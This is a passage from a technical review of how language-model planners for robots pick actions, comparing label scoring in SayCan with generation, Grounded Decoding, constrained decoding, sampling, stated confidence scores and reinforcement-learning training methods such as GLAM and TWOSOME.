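A separate language model set the weights for each task, but weighting every check equally did not change the combined result for any of the four planning models. Choosing the plan that best met the preconditions of its steps matched that result for three of the models and beat it for Pixtral, at 87%.

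Ramesh and Huang also tried selecting by the model's average log-probability per token. They could do this for computer programs but not for the robot plans. With all four models, the most probable program was correct and secure less often than one picked at random from those that passed the hard checks. On questions about a set of documents, however, the same method was the best for two of the four models.

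## What does a fixed list of actions cost, and how can it be widened?

A robot restricted to a fixed list also can't take any action that nobody thought to include. A longer list would allow more actions, but the model has to score every label at every step, and lists grow quickly.

### Counting the labels

A fixed list grows much faster when its labels name a destination as well as an object, because it needs an entry for every pair instead of one per object. In one of the tests in *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023), a simulated arm follows commands like "pick up the cyan block and place it on the cyan bowl". The tasks draw on 57 objects and also name seven sides and corners of the table. If any object can go on any other object or in any of the seven places, the list needs 57 × 63 = 3,591 labels for this one kind of action. Putting letters in order also requires "on the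 right of", which adds another 3,192.

In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in simulated homes. Each step had thousands of possible actions, of which only about 15 were feasible, and the team judged it impractical to score every possible action.

How impractical it is depends on how much work the software repeats. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and each word of the arm's commands is one token, so "pick up the X and place it on the Y" has ten. To get the probability of the last token, the model must process the prompt and the nine tokens before it.

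| Method, for 3,591 labels | Tokens processed per step |
|---|---|
| Process the whole prompt again for each label | 3,623,319 |
| Process the prompt once, then each label | 33,319 |
| Process the prompt and all shared beginnings once | 1,345 |
| Generate a single command, for comparison | 1,009 |

The model's intermediate results for the prompt don't depend on the label, so software can store them and reuse them for every label. This first saving cuts the computation by a factor of more than 100.

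The second saving comes from arranging the labels as a tree. All 3,591 begin with "pick up the", so the model processes those three tokens once and returns the probabilities of all 57 objects together. The software then continues each branch with the object's name and "and place it on the", which takes six tokens, and reads the probabilities of the destinations. Scoring the entire list therefore takes 1,000 + 3 + 57 × 6 = 1,345 tokens, only a third more work than generating one command.

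Real lists save less computation because object names often have several tokens, end markers add one more per label, and labels with different verbs share less text. SayCan's method would also still need 3,591 affordance estimates of what the arm can do. But the language model needs much less computation than the number of labels suggests, so a designer should try both ways of reducing it before giving up on the list.

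### What no list can hold

Some sets of actions are too large to list, however fast the scoring is. The arm's controller, CLIPort, takes a 480-by-640-pixel image and picks one pixel to grasp at and another to place the object on. A list of every pair would have about 94 billion entries.

SayCan avoids this problem by leaving precision to each skill's controller. This works unless the user cares about a detail, such as holding a hot cup by its handle or leaving a glass well away from the edge. The planner can pass on such a detail only if a label already includes it.

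The same is true of a new use for a tool. If a robot's only spatula skills are "pick up the spatula" and "put down the spatula", it can't choose to use the spatula to slide a coin out from under the fridge, even if the language model could describe the movement and the arm could make it. The designer would first have to think of that skill and add it to the list.

Questions are a milder case. A designer can list "ask for help" in advance, but a question such as "do you mean the cup with the chipped handle?" depends on what the robot has found. In Ask-to-Act, the robot generated its questions for this reason. A designer could list a template such as "do you mean the [colour] [object]?", but each combination of colour and object would again need its own entry.

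### Which models give out their probabilities?

To score labels, a robot needs the model's probability for every token of a text the designer supplied. Google's and OpenAI's services have typically offered log-probabilities only for text the model has just generated. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced this feature for Google's Gemini models, covering each chosen token and its top alternatives. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* includes a user's request to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano for the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

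This is enough for lettered options if every letter is among the tokens returned, but not for whole labels. If the model writes "use a vacuum cleaner", the reply doesn't include the probability of the whole label "find a sponge". The designer could add "find" to the end of the prompt and ask again, then "find a", but this takes several requests per label and works only if the service continues a half-finished answer. Even then, the service returns no probability for any token outside the top 20.

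Many newer models return even less. The evidence for this is mostly developers' posts on the companies' forums, which are weaker evidence than official documentation.

| Model | Log-probabilities of its own output |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Returned |
| GPT-5 series with reasoning | Refused |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning off | Returned, except when a schema constrains the output |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Returned |
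| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not returned |

*Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces OpenAI's refusal to return log probabilities back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message that developers get from the GPT-5 series. The exception for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 comes from *GPT-5.1/5.2*, whose author wanted to use the probabilities as a confidence signal for labels but found that they disappeared when a fixed output format was also required.

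J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returns log-probabilities but the two newer models don't. A robot that relied on log-probabilities from the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro would have stopped working, because *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that the feature worked on those versions and then stopped from one day to the next.

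None of these posts covers Gemini 4. For GPT-6 and Claude, the best evidence is Derner's test, in which neither GPT-6 Luna nor Claude Haiku 5.5 returned usable token probabilities. In practice, a designer who wants to score whole labels is mostly limited to open-weight models, which anyone running them can use to score any text.

### Scoring only a few proposals

If the list is too long, the model can propose a few actions and the system can score just those. Liu and colleagues did this to run SayCan in their simulated homes. They used beam search, which builds several texts side by side and keeps only the *k* most probable partial texts after each token. The system then:

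1. takes the *k* likeliest complete actions from the beam search,
2. multiplies each one's probability by its affordance,
3. carries out the action with the highest product.

This avoids a lot of scoring, but a high affordance can no longer make up for a low language-model ranking. Suppose the right action has a language score of 0.02 and an affordance of 1, for a product of 0.02, while the best of five proposals has a language score of 0.30 and an affordance of 0.03, for a product of 0.009. Full scoring would choose the right action, but the beam search would leave it out if the language model ranked it sixth.

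Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse order. They gave the system perfect information about which actions were feasible, and the language model scored only those, about 15 per step. The table shows success rates with the same small language model, GPT-2 medium, after training on each set of tasks. VizALF is a version of ALFWorld with images instead of text descriptions.

| Agent | VizALF, familiar tasks | VizALF, new tasks | VirtualHome, familiar tasks | VirtualHome, new tasks |
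|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the images | 35.4% | 22.4% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Proposes, then scores with learned affordances | 36.6% | 19.3% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Scores only feasible actions, with perfect affordances | 51.2% | 27.8% | 13.6% | 5.0% |

Proposing actions and then scoring them worked hardly better than ignoring the images. We can't tell how much of the gap to the last row is due to good actions missing from the proposals, because the affordances were also worse. Still, the last row suggests that a quick, reliable feasibility check shortens a list better than the model's first guesses do, though such a check is hard to do in a real kitchen and easy only in a simulator.

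A system can also have the model generate plans first and use scoring as a fallback, as the planner Text2Motion does when none of the generated plans is feasible.

### Multiplying at every token

Grounded Decoding drops the list and keeps SayCan's multiplication, but applies it one token at a time, while the model is still writing the command. Write *ℓ* for the instruction, *s* for the state of the world and *w₁* to *w_N* for the command's tokens. The score of a command is

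$$p_{\text{GD}}(w_{1:N}\mid s,\ell)\ \propto\ \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_{\text{LLM}}(w_n\mid w_{1:n-1},\ell)\; p_{\text{G}}(w_{1:n}\mid s)$$

The first factor is the language model's probability for the next token, and the second is the grounding function, which rates how well the text so far fits the world. In the simplest version, the software picks the token with the highest product, adds it to the command and repeats until it reaches an end token such as a full stop. A controller that accepts free text then carries out the command.

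The grounding function therefore has to rate unfinished commands. "Pick up" should get a high rating if the robot can pick up anything, and the rating should fall only when an unreachable object's name is added. Suppose the language model gives "vacuum" a probability of 0.50 and "sponge" 0.30 as the next token after "pick up the". If the room has no vacuum cleaner, the grounding function might rate "vacuum" 0.01 and "sponge" 0.80. Multiplying each probability by its rating gives 0.005 for "vacuum" and 0.24 for "sponge", so the command continues with "sponge".

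The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. It assumes that the instruction and the state are independent, both in general and once the command is known. This gives

$$p(w\mid s,\ell)\ \propto\ \frac{p(w\mid \ell)}{p(w)}\; p(w\mid s)$$

The independence assumption is doubtful, since people usually ask for a cloth when there is a spill. Grounded Decoding then drops the denominator by assuming that all commands are equally likely beforehand. Holtzman and colleagues divide by the same kind of prior to correct for rare wordings, so by dropping it, Grounded Decoding keeps the bias towards common phrases.

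The token-by-token formula also counts the grounding more than once, because it applies a rating to every partial command. If a command names its object at the fourth of ten tokens and the rating stays the same from there on, an object rated 0.8 beats one rated 0.4 by a factor of 2⁷, or 128, instead of 2. The greedy version is less affected because it compares only one token at a time, but a beam search that compares complete commands multiplies all seven ratings together.

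Huang and colleagues tested the method with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, on the tabletop arm and in a grid maze. In the maze, the grounding came from the value function of a controller trained by reinforcement learning. For the arm, it came from CLIPort's scores for each pixel, combined in some tasks with ratings for safety and the user's preferences. The table gives success rates.

| Tasks | Language model alone | Grounded, greedy | Grounded, beam search |
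|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging letters, familiar tasks | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| Blocks and bowls, familiar tasks | 35% | 60% | 77% |
| Packing boxes safely or to the user's taste | 11% | 79% | 78% |
| Arranging letters, new tasks | 19% | 37% | 41% |
| Blocks and bowls, new tasks | 28% | 44% | 50% |
| Maze, easy | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, hard | 54% | 78% | 88% |

The gain is largest on packing, but that comparison is also the least fair. The safety rule, which was to avoid knives and red boxes, applied only in the final test. The safety rating included this rule, but the language model alone had no way to learn it, and the examples in its prompt included packing a knife and using a red box. In the other rows, the grounding also adds information that the language model lacks, but that information is about the scene, and adding it is the purpose of the method.

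The safety rating is also not a ban, since it multiplies forbidden commands by a number slightly above zero.

In a direct comparison, SayCan succeeded 64% of the time, while Grounded Decoding succeeded 60% of the time with beam search and 50% with greedy search. But SayCan used 113.7 times as many tokens as the greedy version, while the beam search version used 4.3 times as many. If action labels that begin with the same words shared the computation for those words, that gap would probably shrink a lot. The stronger argument for Grounded Decoding is that it doesn't require anyone to write a list of actions.

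On a real kitchen robot, the method had a smaller role. The language model first wrote a short thought, such as "I will bring the [kettle chips]", and an object detector influenced only the words in brackets. SayCan's usual scoring then produced the plan. For vague requests like "bring me a fruit", the share of correct plans rose from 33% to 58% and the share of completed tasks from 25% to 44%. For requests that named the object, the results matched SayCan's.

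Giving up the list also removes the guarantee that every command resembles something in the controller's training. If the controller accepts any text, only the grounding function can stop an unfamiliar command. Huang and colleagues built a separate grounding function for each setting, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a single general one is possible.

### Blocking tokens without a full list

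Constrained decoding still guarantees the command's form and takes little more computation than generating one command. The designer can describe the permitted actions by a rule instead of listing them. For the tabletop arm, the rule "pick up the [object] and place it on the [object or place]" covers 57 objects with 63 possible destinations each, but needs only 64 distinct names. Adding an object to the rule takes one new name, while adding it to a list would take more than a hundred new labels.

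But blocking tokens one at a time and scoring whole labels choose actions in different proportions, as the "aa" and "ba" example showed. The two methods can even favour different actions. Suppose a user reports a spill, and the only permitted actions are "wipe the window" and "find a sponge".

| Action | Probability of the first word | Probability of the rest | Whole string | Chosen by blocking tokens | Chosen by scoring |
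|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wipe the window | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 60% | 1.6% |
| find a sponge | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 40% | 98.4% |

The model gives "wipe" a high probability because wiping the counter is a sensible response, but the software then allows only "the window" to follow. The robot goes to clean the window in three cases out of five. If the software always chose the most likely permitted token, the robot would do so every time.

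The error comes from discarding how much probability was left after blocking. A designer who runs the model can record that amount at each token and use it as a weight. Here, "wipe the window" gets a weight of 0.01 and "find a sponge" gets 0.9. Multiplying the 60% and 40% by these weights gives 0.006 and 0.36, the same numbers as scoring the whole strings. For a long list, the software draws many constrained commands and picks among them by weight. This brings back some of the computation, and the software can pick a good action only if it draws one.

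OpenAI offers constrained output on its newer models, but *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports an empty list of log-probabilities whenever this feature was on. So a designer who uses those models can't apply this correction, which requires constraining the output and reading its probabilities at the same time.

### Giving actions their own outputs

A designer who can train the model can add action outputs separate from its vocabulary. In the house-tidying test by Szot and colleagues, such outputs did worse than skill names, probably because they started with no meaning. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a system called ExpA.

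Each new output starts with the weights of the word that describes it. If an action's description is the single token "compare", the action starts with the same score the model would give to writing "compare". The model normally generates text, but its outputs also include routing actions, which switch it to an outside system such as a calculator. After the switch, the softmax covers only that system's actions, so the model can't choose anything else until it returns to text. A single run of the model gives the probability of every available action, and these probabilities need no correction for label length.

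The remaining problem is that an untrained model rarely uses the new outputs. During training, the software therefore creates a second version of an attempt, forcing a routing action where the model was already likely to write that action's description. If no attempt succeeds in the usual way, the difference in reward between the two versions guides training.

In the Countdown puzzle, the model uses a calculator to combine given numbers into a target. ExpA solved 75.1% of the puzzles when trained with a standard method, compared with 58.2% for a model that wrote its calculator commands as text. With the forced attempts, the figures were 80.1% and 67.2%. On ordinary arithmetic, the separate outputs made little difference, and one text-based model did slightly better.

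A second task is closer to a robot's situation because the model had to act to get information. It sorted hidden numbers by comparing two at a time and swapping them. With four numbers, it always sorted them correctly, using 5.7 comparisons on average, while the best possible method needs 4.7. With five numbers, it still made mistakes.

Yue and colleagues didn't test ExpA on a robot. It would suit one with a modest number of stable skills, since every new skill needs a new output and probably some training. The outputs inside each system are also still a fixed list, just a cheaper one. (POAD, a training method from 2024, works on the individual tokens of an action and doesn't need a fixed list.)

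### Sampling when the provider withholds probabilities

If a service returns only text, the simplest substitute for likelihoods is to ask for an action many times and count the answers. The designer then has to decide which answers mean the same action. *CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this for a language model that controls one of two cooks in the game Overcooked. The models in that study were open-weight, so the method was not a workaround for a text-only service, but the matching problem is the same.

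CausalPlan samples a set of actions and takes each one's probability of being sampled, *pₐ*. It also looks up a score *p_c*, learned from recorded games, for how strongly the present situation and the previous action tend to lead to that action. The two are mixed with a weight *γ*, usually 0.5:

$$p_f = \gamma\, p_a + (1-\gamma)\, p_c$$

A softmax then turns the results into shares. The software adds together the shares of answers that differ only in punctuation or capitalization, since they are the same action.

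The order of these steps matters. Suppose the model writes one action in a single way, with a probability of 0.7, and another in three ways, with 0.1 each. Setting the learned scores aside, the second action totals 0.3 and should lose. But a softmax over probabilities brings them closer together, as the section on length explained. The first action gets 38% and the three versions of the second get about 21% each, so merging them gives the second action 62% and it wins. Merging first, then dividing by the total without a softmax, would avoid this.

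The sampling settings also affect which actions can appear. CausalPlan uses a common setting called top-p at 0.9, which keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. An action that begins with a discarded token never appears, however many samples the software draws. On a commercial service, the designer may not control this setting. One commenter in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suspects that OpenAI's newer models accept it but ignore it.

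Even without such a cut-off, an action with a 2% probability has a two-in-three chance of being absent from 20 samples. Ren and colleagues' sampling method had the same problem. Here, an action that isn't sampled can't be chosen, even if its affordance is 1.

Sampling also takes time. For 400 steps of the game, the full CausalPlan method raised the running time from 5 minutes to 15 with the smallest models and from 40 to 68 with the largest, although part of the increase may come from looking up the learned scores. The method also raised the average game score with all four models, by 13% to 29%. Those gains come from the learned scores and a fallback action for when the model suggests nothing valid, so they aren't evidence that sampled probabilities are as good as computed ones.

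### Asking the model for numbers

Asking the model to state its own scores is the substitute that takes the least compute. In *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (2026), Sun, Zhai and colleagues do this in EARN, a method for agents that attempt the same task many times. They prompt the model for five different actions and a confidence score for each, and require the scores to add up to 100, so one reply gives a complete set of shares. They ran Gemma 4 on their own hardware, so they could have read the token probabilities instead.

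EARN then adjusts the shares with what it has stored from earlier attempts. If *p⁰(a)* is an action's stated share and *A(a)* measures how well the action has done before, relative to the other candidates, the new share is

$$p(a) \propto p^0(a)\, e^{0.75\,A(a)}$$

In one text adventure, for example, this raised the share of going north from 60% to 76%.

This formula depends heavily on the confidence values the model outputs. With five candidates, *A* can differ by at most about 3.2 between two actions, so past experience can change their odds by a factor of at most 10.7. If the model outputs 60 for one action and 6 for another, experience can barely reverse their order. If the second value is 5, experience can't reverse it, and few people would trust a model's confidence values to within one point.

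Stated scores also may not match what the model would do. A model that gives going north a score of 60 might choose north in nearly every reply if asked for a single action. Wagner and Abend see this mismatch as a reason to prefer stated scores, though a designer still has to check them. Like any method that starts with proposals, EARN can't compare actions the model didn't propose unless its memory supplies them.

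Sun and colleagues report that EARN had the best or joint-best average score over the last four attempts in 31 of 33 settings, across text adventures, a simulated laboratory and a survival game. This is weaker support for stated scores than it sounds, because in those attempts EARN repeats its most successful earlier sequence for as long as the situation matches, without asking the model for candidates. In the text adventures, these repeats accounted for 79% to 86% of the actions on average. Sun and colleagues also never replaced the stated scores with token probabilities, which would have been the direct test.

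## Does scoring lead to better actions than generating?

A robot that scores a list of actions always picks one from the list, but it can still pick the wrong one. To test whether scoring picks the right action more often than generating does, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks and change only whether it scores actions or generates them. Few experiments come close. The closest is a test in which Ahn and colleagues removed parts of SayCan, and its results don't favour scoring.

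### SayCan without its affordances

In one reduced version of SayCan, PaLM scored the skill labels and the software chose the highest-scoring one, ignoring the affordances. In another, PaLM generated a plan as free text, and the software matched each step to the nearest skill. Both versions planned for the same 101 instructions as the full system. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of correct plans.

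| Family | Instructions | Scoring alone | Generating, then matching | Scoring with affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Abstract nouns | 15 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Abstract verbs | 15 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Structured language | 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Embodiment | 11 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Long-horizon | 15 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 101 | 68 (67%) | 75 (74%) | 85 (84%) |

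Without affordances, generating produced seven more correct plans than scoring. Adding affordances to the scores produced 17 more correct plans than scoring alone. SayCan's gain therefore came from combining the scores with affordances. Scoring helped mainly by giving every skill a number that the software could multiply by the skill's affordance.

With only 101 instructions, we can be fairly confident that affordances helped, but not that generating beats scoring. If we treat the results as separate samples, affordances added 17 percentage points, give or take 12. Generating led scoring by 7 points, give or take 12 or 13, so scoring could actually be slightly better. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that small would require about 670 instructions per method. Full SayCan's ten-point lead over generating is also uncertain on this calculation, with a margin of 11 points. All the versions received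 the same instructions, so comparing their results on each one could narrow these margins.

Five of the 17 plans that affordances fixed came from the embodiment family, which has only 11 instructions. In this family, tasks start at different stages of completion. If the user wants a coke on the counter and the robot is already holding the can, the right plan leaves out finding it and picking it up. Neither reduced version had information about what the robot was holding, so both did badly. On the other 90 instructions, scoring alone got 73% right, generating 79% and full SayCan 87%.

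Adding affordances to scoring cut the number of wrong plans by about half, from 33 to 16. Ahn and colleagues write that affordances nearly double performance compared with the versions that lack them, but the planning success rate was 84% with affordances and 67% and 74% without them, which is far from double.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* didn't test generation with affordances. The reason it gives is that a generated plan has no probability for each option, so SayCan's formula has nothing to multiply by the affordance. But the software could still have looked up the affordance of each matched skill and asked PaLM for a different step whenever it was low. That might have fixed some of the embodiment failures too. Without that test, we can't tell whether scoring did anything more than make the affordances easy to add.

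### A generating planner against a well-informed SayCan

*LLM-Planner* (Song, Sadler and colleagues, 2022) gives a generating model information about the scene. GPT-3 writes a list of subgoals, such as "Navigation potato, Pickup potato, Navigation microwave", and separate software turns each subgoal into movements. If a subgoal fails or takes too long, the software adds a list of the objects the robot's camera has detected so far to the prompt, and GPT-3 rewrites the rest of the plan. For example, if the robot can't find a potato but has detected a fridge, the new plan may start with looking in the fridge.

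The test used ALFRED, a set of tasks in simulated homes with 115 types of object, where a task takes about 50 small movements on average. For comparison, Song and colleagues built a version of SayCan with the same GPT-3 model as LLM-Planner and the same way of picking relevant examples for the prompt. They also gave it what they call an unfair advantage, because they supplied every object in the home and what the robot could do with each, and listed only skills for objects that were present. LLM-Planner had to discover the objects during the task.

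| Planner | Correct plans, new homes | Completed tasks, new homes | Correct plans, familiar homes | Completed tasks, familiar homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan with perfect object information | 37.6% | 9.9% | 35.2% | 12.3% |
| LLM-Planner, one plan written at the start | 43.2% | 14.3% | 39.9% | 15.8% |
| LLM-Planner with replanning | 46.6–68.3% | 15.4% | 50.3–71.8% | 16.5% |

The ranges in the last row come from two ways of judging a plan that changes during the task. The lower figure is for the whole generated plan, and the higher one is for the plan the robot successfully carried out.

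The most informative comparison is in the middle row, where GPT-3 wrote the entire plan before the robot moved, with no information about the home, and still planned better than a version of SayCan with complete information about what was in it. Task completion is a poorer measure of planning because other parts of the robot failed so often. On tasks that involve heating something, for example, 36% of the plans in new homes were right, but the robot completed only 1.8% of the tasks, largely because its object detector missed the microwave.

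This is stronger evidence for generation than SayCan's own test, though it has weaknesses. Song and colleagues tuned the wording, punctuation and layout of LLM-Planner's prompt on their training examples, but kept the original code's settings for their version of SayCan. A plan also had to match the reference plan exactly, so a plan with a harmless extra step counted as wrong. SayCan, which chooses its steps one at a time, may be more likely to add such a step or stop early.

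LLM-Planner also steers its generation by slightly raising the probability of every token that belongs to a permitted action or object, and of tokens for objects the robot has seen. This helps when the user's word differs from the simulator's, such as when the user mentions a recycling bin and the simulator calls it "GarbageCan". In a test on the 100 training examples, removing this adjustment lowered plan accuracy from 40.6% to 38.1%, while choosing the prompt's examples at random instead of by similarity to the task lowered it to 17.5%. The second drop is much larger than the first, and about four times the gap between the one-plan version and SayCan.

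SayCan also called GPT-3 22 times per task on average, compared with 7 for LLM-Planner, even though the perfect information had shortened its list.

### When the second-best action is useful

Generated text usually shows only the model's first choice, but the probabilities also show when another choice was close behind. In *LAMS*, Tao, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how useful that second choice is on a real robot arm.

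The arm can move in three directions, rotate in three ways, and open or close its gripper, but the user has only a joystick that tilts up, down, left and right. Each tilt therefore has to control different movements at different times. Tilting the joystick up, for instance, can move the arm forward, raise it, pitch the gripper up or open the gripper. Users normally switch between these movements by hand, which is tiring in a long task. In LAMS, GPT-4o uses a description of where the arm and the objects are to choose what each tilt does. It chooses at the start of a task and again whenever the user pauses for 1.5 seconds.

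After the model writes its answer, the software reads the probability of each alternative where the movement's name appears. It normally takes the most likely movement. But if the user has just made that movement and then paused, they probably want something else, so the software takes the second most likely one, provided its probability is above 0.2.

Suppose the user has moved the arm forward and stopped, and GPT-4o gives "move forward" a probability of 0.55, "move up" 0.30, "pitch up" 0.10 and "open gripper" 0.05. A system that follows the written answer would offer "move forward" again, while LAMS would switch to "move up". If "move up" had a probability of only 0.15, LAMS would stay with "move forward".

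Tao and colleagues compared LAMS with a version that always follows the written answer. One researcher used each version to open a bottle and pour its contents into a bowl three times in a row, with the objects in different places, and repeated the series five times. By the third attempt, the researcher had to correct LAMS by hand 3.4 times on average and the other version 1.4 times more. This is a cleaner comparison than either of the SayCan tests because the model and the options stay the same and only the use of the probabilities changes.

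But this comparison had only one user, who had helped develop the system. Ten participants later tried LAMS against three other ways of switching, but none of them used the version that always follows the written answer. LAMS also turns each manual correction into a written rule and adds it to the prompt, which seems to matter more than the probabilities. In the participants' third attempt, a version without these rules needed about 3 more corrections than LAMS for pouring and about 5 more for putting a book on a shelf.

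A generating model could probably do the same job without probabilities. The software could ask it for the two most suitable movements in order and use the second when the user has just made the first. But the ranking wouldn't show how close the two were in suitability, which the 0.2 threshold checks.

### Training the scores by trial and error

All the results so far come from language models that nobody had trained on the task. Scoring has a further use in training, because action probabilities already form what reinforcement learning calls a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. Carta and colleagues, with GLAM, and Tan and colleagues, with TWOSOME, train this policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method from 2017. Training works roughly like this:

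1. The language model scores the candidates, and the software draws one at random according to the shares. The agent carries it out.
2. The environment returns a reward, which is often zero until the task is finished.
3. A critic, a small network attached to the language model, estimates how much reward the agent should expect from each situation. The advantage *A* is how much better or worse the action turned out than the critic expected.
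4. The software adjusts the language model so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

PPO limits how far one round of training can move an action's probability. If *r* is the new probability divided by the old one, the software tries to raise the average of

$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

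With *ε* at 0.2, if an action had a 20% probability, training gains nothing from raising it above 24% when the action worked well, or from lowering it below 16% when it worked badly. Small steps matter because the software collected its experience with the old policy, and that experience becomes misleading if the policy changes too much.

PPO trains only each label's share of the probability within the list. If every label's string probability doubled, the raw shares wouldn't change, so PPO doesn't directly train the model to move probability from unlisted text onto the labels. A model trained this way may still write an invalid action if it later generates freely, much as Huang and Ontañón's agents made invalid moves once their mask was removed.

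#### GLAM in a grid world

Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter language model from Google, in their grid world. The tasks included going to an object, putting one object next to another, and finding the key to a locked door. The agent succeeded in 80% of attempts after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. An agent without a language model, which received the grid as symbols, still succeeded in only about 40% of attempts after 1.5 million steps.

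To find out what pretraining contributed, they also trained a version of the network without its pretrained weights, except for the token vectors, and with a separate output for each action. This version stayed below 20%. In another test, they kept the scoring method but removed the pretraining, and the agent failed to learn. Scoring therefore wasn't enough by itself. It worked because the pretrained language model already assigned useful probabilities to words like "left" and "forward".

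Trial and error also beat imitation. On the task of going to an object, the agent trained with rewards succeeded 82% of the time. A copy trained to imitate a program that always succeeds, using the same number of steps, succeeded 73% of the time. When Carta and colleagues replaced the objects' names with invented words, such as "faze dax", the rates fell to 74% and 63%.

However, the trained agent depended heavily on the wording of its actions. Replacing the labels with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", cut its success rate by 87%, to 12%. When the whole environment was translated into French, the agent reached an object in 2% of attempts, compared with 30% for an agent that acts at random. A designer who trains a scoring agent therefore can't safely rename its skills afterwards.

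#### TWOSOME in a kitchen and a home

Tan and colleagues used a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and tasks with more varied actions. They kept LLaMA's original parameters fixed and trained only about 4.2 million added ones, so the training fit on a single GPU.

Two tasks take place in the Overcooked kitchen, where the agent makes a tomato salad or a salad of tomato and lettuce. It earns 0.2 points for chopping a correct ingredient and 1 for serving the right dish, and it loses a little as time passes. The other two tasks take place in VirtualHome. In one, the agent heats a pancake. In the other, it fetches chips and milk, turns on the TV and sits down on the sofa. It can't turn on the TV with chips in one hand and milk in the other, so it has to learn to put something down first. Both VirtualHome tasks give a single point, only at the end.

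The table shows final success rates, averaged over three training runs where there was training.

| Task | LLaMA, untrained | Trained, raw scores | Trained, per token | Trained, per word | PPO without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 36% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heating a pancake | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
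| Snacks in front of the TV | 45% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 33% |

TWOSOME with per-word scores learned the best policy for the simpler salad from 10,000 samples and for the harder one from 80,000. Ordinary PPO needed more than 500,000 steps to converge on the harder salad. It served both dishes, but less efficiently than TWOSOME. In the home tasks, PPO learned nothing until Tan and colleagues removed the irrelevant actions from its list, and even then only one of its three runs mastered the TV task. LLaMA helps when the only reward comes at the end, because an agent that starts at random may never reach that reward, while untrained LLaMA already heats the pancake four times out of five and can learn from those successes.

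Length normalisation made training more reliable. With raw scores, one run in three failed completely on two of the tasks. Performance often rose quickly at first, because some short labels happened to be good actions, and then collapsed. Per-token and per-word scores both reached perfect success rates, so the reason to prefer per-word scores is speed, mainly in the kitchen.

Tan and colleagues report that TWOSOME outperforms SayCan, but their "SayCan" is their own untrained LLaMA agent (the untrained column above), which scores the same list with every affordance set to 1. It lacks both the affordances and the much larger model that produced SayCan's gain. The comparison shows that training a scoring agent helps a great deal, but it is very little evidence about the robot system that Ahn and colleagues built.

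The same untrained agent is the baseline for tests on tasks that the trained agents hadn't practised.

| New task | Trained on | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating cheese | pancake | 66% | 100% |
| Heating a hamburger | pancake | 79% | 100% |
| Heating an apple pie | pancake | 85% | 100% |
| Heating a pizza | pancake | 64% | 100% |
| Washing a plate | pancake | 65% | 100% |
| Doing the laundry | pancake | 35% | 100% |
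| Snacks in front of the TV | pancake | 4% | 97% |
| Heating a pancake | TV | 66% | 77% |

The first four tasks only replace the pancake with another food. Washing a plate and doing the laundry are more impressive, though they follow the same pattern of opening a machine, putting something in and closing it. The jump from 4% to 97% on the TV task is the most striking result but also the hardest to interpret, because the earlier table gives untrained LLaMA 45% on what appears to be the same task. The pancake score also differs, at 81% in the earlier table and 66% in this one. Training on the pancake clearly helped with the TV task under either baseline, but the size of the benefit depends on which one is right.

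None of the five methods Tan and colleagues tested generates actions freely. Carta and colleagues didn't train a generating agent either, and chose scoring for the practical reasons given earlier. Both studies show that scoring is a workable way to train a language model on a robot's experience, but not that training a generating model would work less well. Tan and colleagues also concede that an ordinary PPO agent, where it can learn the task, trains far faster and more cheaply than a language model.

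### Which token earned the reward?

In *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) object that GLAM and TWOSOME treat each action as a unit. When an action turns out well, training raises the probability of its whole label without identifying which token made it a good choice.

In their example, three candidate actions differ only in the last token, and the correct one is "walk to kitchen". Suppose the model gives "walk" a probability of 0.5, "to" a probability of 1 and "kitchen" a probability of 0.2, so the whole string has a probability of 0.10. Training could double this by raising "kitchen" to 0.4, which would help the agent choose correctly. It could also double it by raising "walk" to 1, but that would double the probability of "walk to bedroom" too, and the agent would be no more likely to choose the kitchen over the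 bedroom.

The objection holds for string probabilities but is weaker for the shares that TWOSOME trains. If all the candidates begin with "walk to" and have the same length, raising the probability of those shared tokens doesn't change any candidate's share, because the increase cancels out when the software divides by the total. Training can then change the shares only through the tokens that differ, such as "kitchen".

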